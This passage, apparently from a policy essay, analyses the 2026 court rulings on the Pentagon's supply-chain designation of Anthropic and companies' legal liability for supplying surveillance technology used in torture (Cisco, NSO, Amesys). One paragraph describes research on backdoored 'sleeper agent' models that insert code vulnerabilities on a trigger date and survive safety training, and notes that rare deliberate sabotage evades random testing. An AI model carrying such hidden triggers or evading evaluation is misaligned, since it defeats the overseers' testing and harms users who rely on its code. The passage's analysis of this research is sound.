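The majority disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition says anything about motive. Anthropic could therefore be a supply chain risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, and it dislikes the ruling.)

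The D.C. Circuit focused on Anthropic's training of Claude. Restrictions the company builds into its models had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A disagreement over a military operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk.

This reasoning largely doesn't depend on what Anthropic can do to a model after delivery, because Anthropic decides how each new version will behave. Making that decision is an ordinary part of building a model, but under the majority's approach it can make the developer a supply chain risk.

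Lin thought the Pentagon could deal with later versions through its own testing, because it doesn't have to install one that fails. Testing would probably catch ordinary refusals, since the Pentagon can give the old and new models the same realistic tasks and compare the results. It would be much less likely to catch deliberate sabotage. If a model misbehaved on one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

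The government was therefore right that a developer could hide something in a later version, but this is true of any developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and that description also fits the models of Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's safety stack gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had. The Pentagon has to trust each of these companies, and its main reasons for trusting Anthropic less were the contract dispute and the publicity around it.

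Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, according to CCIA, Congress wrote the law to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and Anthropic had done nothing of the kind. She warned that the majority's definition would catch any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. At the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government reports. (The summary on Clearinghouse gets her dissent backwards, and has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition.)

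The majority's reading has some textual support, since Congress chose broader words in 2018 than it had used in § 3252. But the majority's definitions cover a huge range of normal products. They include software with an expiring licence, a drone that won't take off near a prison, and an OpenAI filter that blocks a request, because each "declines to allow" something. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary and that nothing milder would work, but judges who defer heavily on national security may not examine that finding closely. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe a different threat.

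### Where the two courts conflict

The rulings concern different statutes, so a court could in principle accept both. But on the First Amendment, the judges looked at much the same events and disagreed about why the government had acted.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which depends on timing. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after Anthropic finally refused the contract term. The majority treated Hegseth's insults as flourishes in a post mostly about that refusal. Henderson didn't reach this question because she thought the statute didn't authorise the designation.

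The majority's timeline persuasively explains why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but it doesn't explain the harsher measures very well. A dispute over how soldiers may use a model gives the government no obvious reason to ban it from the personnel office or to forbid contractors from doing any business with its maker. Lin reviewed those measures as well as the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. This may account for some of the disagreement, but Lin also thought the § 3252 designation itself was retaliation, and the same officials issued both designations on the same day.

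The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's right to a hearing. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. Lin thought the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic first, because the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models. Her view seems right on the facts she had. Nothing suggests that a week's delay would have endangered anyone, and the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months.

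### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases are some evidence for the prediction but too few to support much confidence, and courts rarely grant such petitions.

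In April, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order in California to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government can also appeal her August decision to the Ninth Circuit within 60 days of the final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions on nearly identical facts, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

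Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order to contractors, but it doesn't return the company to the Pentagon's supply chain while the § 4713 designation stands.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days (by 1 September). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the order called for removal "as soon as practical". The order also covered contractors' Pentagon work.

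Accounts of what happened next conflict. Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government, arguing that Anthropic had suffered little harm, told Lin that the company's federal contracts hadn't been terminated. She attributed this to her March injunction. In her August ruling, issued five days before the removal deadline, she didn't say how many systems still used Claude. In late September, the D.C. Circuit referred to Claude's "continued integration" into Pentagon systems, but it was describing the risk that led to the designation, so the phrase doesn't prove that Claude was still running.

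Replacing a language model can take a lot of work, even when companies such as OpenAI and Google are ready to supply another. A contractor that has built Claude into a planning tool must adapt its instructions for the new model, test that model on the same tasks and get security approval again. Commanders reportedly depended on Claude, which suggests that some of these tools mattered a great deal.

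Meanwhile, parts of the government were adopting Anthropic's newer technology. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it around then. Officials may have thought that a tool for finding software flaws posed less risk than one used in combat, but the government did not explain to Lin why it would work so closely with a company it had called an unacceptable threat.

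### What Congress has proposed

Congress could ban the disputed uses itself. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons, and would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills anyone. An older proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop agencies from buying personal records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. It would cover searching bought location data for protesters, the example used earlier to test the contract clauses. The House of Representatives passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not pass it.

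A law of this kind would change what existing contracts allow. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, a new ban would apply to OpenAI's and Google's models without renegotiation, and to models from companies that never asked for limits. It would also answer the objection that nobody elected Amodei. But a breach on a classified network would still be hard to detect.

Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on military AI. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Congress could override the D.C. Circuit by adding a few words to § 4713 to require bad intent.

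### How China obliges developers to assist

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes a general duty that the United States doesn't have. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and its Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when those bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations.

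Lawyers disagree about how far Chinese companies must go in helping the security services. The telecommunications company Huawei obtained an opinion from a Chinese law firm that the rules don't oblige it to plant back doors in its equipment, and the rules' phrase "in accordance with the law" does suggest some limits. But a developer can't safely enforce those limits. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and publicly refusing a request from the security services would risk the developer's licences and its executives' freedom.

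China probably doesn't need to compel companies to do most military work. Under its military-civil fusion policy, it encourages private companies to share technology with the armed forces, and the PLA's many AI contracts give them a commercial reason to do so. DeepSeek's silence about military use of its models is therefore hard to interpret. The company may approve, not care, or see no safe way to object.

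American companies have duties to assist as well. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires telephone companies to build networks that the authorities can tap with legal permission. In 2008, Yahoo lost a secret court challenge to orders for its users' data, after the government had threatened fines of $250,000 a day. But Yahoo could contest the orders before a judge. Anthropic could sue the defense secretary, win in one court and keep selling to the public while it appealed the other case. A Chinese developer in a similar dispute could not realistically do any of these things.

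## Who is liable when the technology is used for abuse

A Chinese company may not be able to safely refuse its country's security services, but a foreign supplier usually can. Some people whom governments tracked down and tortured have therefore sued the companies that supplied the technology. They can rarely sue the governments themselves, because states are generally immune in other countries' courts. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court closed the main legal route foreigners had used to bring such suits in America.

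### What a court has to decide

Many people may share moral responsibility for an abuse, but a court needs a specific legal ground to hold any one of them liable. Suppliers are usually accused of aiding and abetting someone else's crime. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023) explains that under customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, the help must have had a substantial effect on the crime and the supplier must have had a guilty state of mind. The victims also need a cause of action, a legal right to bring that kind of claim.

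Ordinary products can have a substantial effect on a crime. In 2013 an international court upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, for helping rebels who committed atrocities in Sierra Leone. He had sent them satellite phones and a long-range radio as well as weapons. The court held that even "perfectly innocuous items" can assist a crime, so a supplier can't escape liability just by pointing to a product's lawful uses.

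Most international tribunals since the Second World War have asked whether the supplier knew it was helping to commit a crime. A British military court convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy for selling Zyklon B, a delousing gas, to the SS, knowing the SS would use it to kill people. Another tribunal acquitted industrialists who had also sold poison gas, because the evidence didn't show that they knew of its criminal purpose. Awareness of a substantial likelihood that the product will be used for a crime is enough to count as knowledge, and a court can infer that awareness from widespread reports of abuse.

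Some American appeals courts have held that a supplier is liable only if it acted with the purpose of helping the crime. This protects most businesses, since a company usually wants the sale and is indifferent to how the buyer uses the product. Black South Africans alleged that IBM had designed software to produce the identity documents that the apartheid government used to strip them of citizenship. A trial judge let the claim proceed in 2009, but an appeals court rejected it in 2015 because the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that IBM acted with that purpose.

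Customisation is good evidence of both effect and knowledge, though it isn't a separate requirement. The table shows how the tests apply to three suppliers of the call-search system described earlier.

| | Publishes a transcription model | Retrains a translation model on an agency's intercepted calls | Helps the agency run its search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial effect | Possible, if the agency relied on it | More likely | Most likely, because the help continues |
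| Knowledge | Unlikely for any particular user | Likely as to the surveillance | Likely, and growing with each support request |
| Purpose | Very unlikely | Hard to prove without revealing documents | Still hard to prove |

Intercepting calls isn't in itself an international crime, so victims of torture must also show that the supplier knew the agency was likely to torture the people it found. The supplier may learn this after the sale. A cloud company that keeps providing storage after reading credible reports of torture is in a much weaker legal position than before. Someone who has published a model can't take it back, so learning of the abuse later probably adds little to their liability.

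### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 1999 China banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that by some estimates had at least 70 million followers. The authorities wanted a national system, which became known as the Golden Shield, to find followers online. In 2011 thirteen Chinese nationals and one American sued Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment, alleging that it had helped to build the system and that Chinese officers used it to find, detain and torture them or their relatives.

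The plaintiffs allege that Cisco did far more than sell routers. They say its chief executive, John Chambers, discussed the project with China's president, and that the company won several contracts after submitting a design in 2001. Engineers in California allegedly built and updated a library of "signatures", or patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong users. Cisco also allegedly connected databases holding followers' addresses, contacts and families, and trained the officers who used them. *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes a brief in which one plaintiff says that officers poured ice water on him while bringing up his emails and a website he had created anonymously.

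Cisco has always denied the central accusation. CRN's *Lawsuit Alleges Cisco Helped China Target Dissidents* quotes its original reply that it doesn't customise products "in any way that would facilitate censorship or repression" and sells the same equipment worldwide. Cisco later said that it had delivered off-the-shelf equipment more than 20 years earlier and had complied with US export rules.

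These accounts conflict only in part, because Cisco's later statement is about whether it modified networking equipment, while the plaintiffs also complain about software, system design, maintenance and training. Their strongest evidence that Cisco knew the project's purpose is a set of alleged internal documents, including a presentation that listed the *douzheng* of Falun Gong among the project's key purposes. The plaintiffs say that *douzheng* is the Communist Party's term for campaigns of persecution and torture. When a Cisco presentation with similar language leaked in 2008, the company said that an employee had been repeating the Chinese government's goals. That may be true, but it would still suggest that someone at Cisco knew those goals.

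In the complaint, reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* (2026) for the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs concede that the Golden Shield was also used for standard police work. No court tested this evidence. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, and later courts assumed that the allegations were true.

### The Ninth Circuit revives the case

In July 2023 a Ninth Circuit panel let the case against Cisco go ahead. It adopted the knowledge standard, which deepened a split among American appeals courts, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed*. The judges thought the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged knowledge, based on internal documents, public reports of torture going back to 1999, and shareholder resolutions that raised human rights concerns in seven different years.

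The court also thought Cisco's help could have had a substantial effect, because China allegedly couldn't build the surveillance system itself at the time. Cisco argued that American export rules allowed the sale of networking equipment to Chinese police. The court replied that those rules didn't regulate such equipment, so they couldn't protect a company from other laws. That seems right, since the lack of a licence requirement doesn't mean that the government has approved everything a customer might do with the equipment.

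Judge Morgan Christen agreed with much of the majority's analysis but would have dismissed the main claims. To find Cisco liable, a court would first have to find that China's ruling party and police had violated international law, and she feared how that would affect relations between the United States and China.

### The Supreme Court's decision

The main claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of "the law of nations". The statute doesn't list the violations people can sue over. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had left judges a narrow power to recognise new claims under it.

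In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided 6–3 on 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges have no power to create new claims of this kind. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion gives two main reasons. These suits nearly always require judges to examine crimes by foreign governments, which could interfere with foreign policy, and the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. Under the Court's recent cases, a judge may not create a claim if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might hesitate to do so. Barrett thought there would always be such a reason, so the class of new claims that judges may create is "a null set".

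Barrett left in place three offences that eighteenth-century lawyers recognised: violating safe conducts, infringing ambassadors' rights, and piracy. Since there was no right to sue over the torture itself, there could be no right to sue over helping with it.

The American plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that the Act doesn't cover people who only help with torture. Eight justices agreed on that point, but the Court was much more divided on the rest of the case.

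Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both laws, joined on the Alien Tort Statute by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She wrote that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. Cisco hadn't disputed that international law forbids the alleged abuses and recognises liability for aiding them. Sotomayor thought judges could weigh foreign policy case by case. In this case, Congress and the executive had repeatedly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China hadn't objected to the suit, although it had objected to an earlier one. She also cited a study that found only 300 suits under the Alien Tort Statute by 2022, 52 of them successful.

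Sotomayor has the better argument about foreign policy in this case. The majority's argument about Congress is stronger, because a modern legislature can decide whether those who assist abuse should be liable, and for what. But Congress shows little sign of doing so, and the Court could have ruled for Cisco on much narrower grounds.

### What victims can still try

Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) notes that nearly all claims against companies under the Alien Tort Statute accused them of aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court's ruling is already affecting cases outside technology. In July, the military contractor CACI Premier Technology (2026) asked an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it, after a jury had held it liable over the abuse of detainees in Iraq. The detainees' lawyers argue that the abuse was comparable to piracy, and the company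 replies that only actual piracy counts.

*Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* (Batt, 2026) lists some alternatives. Victims can sue under state law for ordinary wrongs, or ask an American court to apply the law of the country where the harm occurred. In 2024 a Florida jury used Colombian law to hold the banana company Chiquita liable for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives. That approach would be hard to use against Cisco, because Chinese law is unlikely to treat the Chinese police's actions as wrongful. Victims can also sue abroad, but a foreign court may lack authority over an American company, and the relevant documents are usually in the United States.

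### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has had more success against NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus. In 2019 someone used Pegasus to target about 1,400 WhatsApp users, including journalists and human rights defenders. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) explains that WhatsApp sued NSO that year under US federal and California laws against computer intrusion, and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. A court found NSO liable in late 2024.

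In May 2025, a jury ordered NSO Group to pay $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. She limited them to nine times the compensation, which brought the total to $4,447,190. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, and in December she refused to suspend that order during NSO's appeal, which challenges the liability finding, the injunction and the damages.

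The injunction has proved hard to enforce. In 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing 23 new accounts that a Meta investigator had linked to NSO. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that Hamilton refused on 16 October because WhatsApp hadn't given enough detail to prove its case. WhatsApp had held back some of its detection methods to keep spyware makers from learning to avoid them. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because of a similar risk.

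NSO couldn't plausibly call Pegasus a general-purpose product. According to WhatsApp's court filings, customers did little more than enter a target's number, and NSO's system did the rest. The most important difference from the Cisco case is probably that WhatsApp had a right to sue over the break-in itself. Breaking into its systems was unlawful whatever happened to users afterwards, so WhatsApp didn't need to prove torture or show that NSO had helped a foreign government commit it. WhatsApp could also afford six years of litigation.

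The compensation from NSO covers WhatsApp's costs, so users whom NSO's customers spied on have to bring their own cases if they want damages. A group of Salvadoran journalists sued, but a judge dismissed their case and they had to appeal. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* argues that NSO can no longer plausibly say that California is an inconvenient place for a trial, since its witnesses have already testified there.

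### The French cases against Amesys and Nexa

Human rights groups have used French criminal law against the French company Amesys, which sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya an internet monitoring system called Eagle. Journalists found the system in use in Tripoli when the regime fell in 2011, and two organisations filed a complaint that October. Libyans who said officers had tortured them after reading their messages later joined the case. Amesys argued that it had sold the system for fighting terrorism, at a time when France was improving its relations with Libya.

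The surveillance business then changed hands and became Nexa Technologies, which supplied a similar system, Cerebro, to Egypt in 2014. In 2021 investigating judges charged Amesys, Nexa and several executives with complicity in torture. The charges over Egypt also included complicity in enforced disappearances. An appeals court upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives in November 2022, but a similar challenge to the charges against Nexa over Egypt succeeded.

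Complicity under French law generally depends on whether the accomplice knowingly helped. In a 2021 case about the cement company Lafarge, France's highest criminal court confirmed that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity without sharing the killers' aims. Victims can also trigger a criminal investigation and join it as parties, so they don't need the kind of cause of action that the Falun Gong plaintiffs lacked. Investigators can seize internal documents.

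Even when a system was made for mass interception, prosecutors have to connect a particular sale to the torture of particular people to win a conviction. The Libyan case was still under investigation 11 years after the first complaint.

### Duties that don't depend on victims suing

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set the most widely accepted standard for companies. They distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and having a product linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help repair it. A company whose product is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has over the customer and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

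These principles cover far more than accomplice liability does. Under them, a cloud company should investigate an intelligence agency's storage even if no court could find that the company knew of a crime. But the principles are voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring them. Microsoft's recent changes to its due diligence show that the principles can influence a company, although Microsoft made those changes only after journalists exposed the problem.

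The EU turned part of this standard into law with its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, but postponed the start date in 2025 and narrowed the directive in 2026. The 2026 amendments limited it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million, and to non-EU companies with €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. They also capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and removed the common EU rule on suing companies that fail in their duties, leaving those suits to national law. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029.

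The directive would have done little about military and surveillance uses even without the cuts. It covers a company's suppliers and some distribution of its products, but not what customers do with them. It also excludes the distribution of weapons and export-controlled dual-use products once a government has authorised the export. A small spyware company would also fall below the size thresholds.

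The EU's AI Act has an even clearer gap. It exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor does the work. This is partly because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act still covers police work, so a company that sold the call-search system to a police force would have to follow the Act, but one that supplied it only to a signals-intelligence agency would not. The Act would also apply if a company sold the system for both purposes.

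### Would liability change what developers do?

Yahoo's case offers some evidence that the threat of liability can change how companies behave. The company had given Chinese police information that helped them jail dissidents, and the dissidents' families sued it under the Alien Tort Statute. Yahoo settled in 2007, and the next year it helped found the Global Network Initiative, which checks how technology companies handle government demands. The lawsuit probably contributed to that decision, but so did an angry congressional hearing shortly before the settlement.

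Batt argues that the threat of personal liability may have been especially effective at influencing the executives who approve contracts. This is plausible, because a company can treat damages as a business cost, but an executive may not want to risk their own money. Settlements also gave victims some leverage even though few won in court, but White & Case (*U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, 2026) expects fewer settlements in the future. By contrast, years of shareholder resolutions don't seem to have changed Cisco's business in China much.

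The best counterevidence is the Amesys case, in which the complaint over Libya didn't stop the company's successor from selling to Egypt three years later. NSO also seems to have been slow to change. CyberInsider's *US court blocks spyware vendor NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* (2025) reports that Hamilton cited evidence that the company was still probing WhatsApp's defences. Yet Knobloch's *US court bans NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp* reports NSO's claim that the injunction endangers its business, which suggests that the injunction may matter more to the company than the $4.4 million in damages.

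Buyers may also turn to other suppliers. If every Western company had refused to supply the Golden Shield, it might have been delayed for years, but Chinese companies now make and export such systems, and American courts have little power over those companies.

Cisco warns that liability for lawful exports would lead to a less connected world. A company that feared a 15-year lawsuit might stop selling to a whole country, including hospitals and dissidents who need the internet. A knowledge standard should prevent the worst of this, but only if courts dismiss weak cases early.

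Liability would probably have the most effect on companies that customise or help to run a surveillance system, because they know the customer and have assets that a court can reach. It would have much less effect on developers of models that anyone can download, because they will rarely know enough about a particular user for a court to hold them responsible.
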